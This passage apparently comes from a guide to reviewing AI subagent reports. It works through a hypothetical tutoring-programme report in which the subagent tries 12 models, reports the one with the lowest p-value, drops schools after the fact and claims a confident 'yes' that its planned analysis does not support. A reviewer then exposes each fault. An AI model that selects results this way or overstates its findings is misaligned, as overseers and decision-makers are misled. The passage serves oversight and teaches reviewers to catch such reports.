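3. the source passages, including the strongest evidence against the answer;
4. the subagent's answer and explanation, after the reviewer has recorded a provisional judgment.

*When Should Humans Step In?* also recommends getting the human's judgment before showing the AI's reasons. But Recchia's participants recorded an initial view before looking at any evidence, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Their first view may often have been little more than a guess. A reviewer who has already read the plan and the passages has a firmer basis for disagreeing. None of these studies tested the whole sequence, so a developer should first try it on reports with known faults.

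### The complete tutoring report

Suppose the tutoring subagent fills in every field honestly but still answers "yes". Its report might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | "Does the programme raise reading scores? We expect it does." Search the education ministry's evaluations. | Harness |
| Answer | Yes, by about 6 points (p = 0.03). Confidence: 90%. | Subagent |
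| Conditions | Only schools with at least 50 pupils | Subagent |
| Plan | Saved at 10:02, before the data arrived. Include all schools. Answer "yes" only if the gain is at least 2 points and p ≤ 0.05. | Subagent, with the time from the harness |
| Attempts | 12 models. Planned model: 1 point, p = 0.61 (entry 22). Reported model: number 9 (entry 30). | Harness |
| Selection rule | Lowest p-value | Subagent |
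| Changes of plan | Dropped small schools after model 4 because their scores were noisy. Would restore them if their scores varied no more than those of large schools. | Subagent, before model 5 |
| Coverage | 14 searches, 31 distinct results, 5 opened. Ministry's evaluations not searched. | Harness |
| Path | Opened article A (yes, 65%), article B (yes, 80%), then article C (yes, 90%). Did not open an evaluation listed third in the first search. | Harness, with provisional answers from the subagent |
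| Sources | Articles A, B and C, with saved passages. Origin of the figure not traced. | Harness and subagent |
| Failures | One dataset did not load (entry 8). | Harness |
| Not verified | What the unopened evaluation found, and whether small schools differ in other ways | Subagent |
| Irreversible actions | Overwrote the original data with a cleaned copy. Backup saved. | Harness |
| Trace | Entries 1 to 33, saved with the briefing | Harness |

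The report passes the first two steps. Every field has an entry, and the log contains a model that gave 6 points with p = 0.03. A reviewer who stopped there would accept it. The third and fourth steps expose the faults:

| Hidden fault | Field that exposes it | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among 12 models | Plan, attempts and selection rule | Applies the original rule. A gain of 1 point with p = 0.61 does not justify a "yes". |
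| A doubtful reason for dropping small schools | Changes of plan | Compares how much scores vary at small and large schools |
| Leading brief and one-sided search | Brief and path | Runs a neutral search and opens the evaluation, which covers a different age group |
| Possible effect of reading order | Path | Requests a replay if the answer still matters after the other checks |
| Three articles from one press release | Sources | Notices the same quotation in all three passages, finds the press release and counts them as one source |
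| Early stop | Coverage | Asks the subagent to search the ministry's evaluations |
| Missing dataset | Failures | Asks the subagent to load it again and run the planned model |

The press release also reveals the 30-session condition that all three articles left out.

The reviewer returns the report and asks the subagent to search the ministry's evaluations and run the planned model on the missing dataset. Suppose the search finds nothing relevant and the dataset still won't load. The subagent changes its headline to "Unsettled", gives the planned result beside the 6 points and lists the dataset as unavailable. The orchestrator can accept this version for a general briefing. If the school board is about to decide on funding, the orchestrator should escalate the question to a human, who might ask the ministry for the data.

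These checks could still miss one fault. Suppose the programme used to have a different name, and a good study under the old name found no effect, but neither the subagent's 14 searches nor the reviewer's neutral search included that name. The coverage record would be accurate, every quotation would match its source, and a replay would probably use the same search terms. The report can support only "not found in these searches", and someone who knew the programme's history would have to suggest another search.
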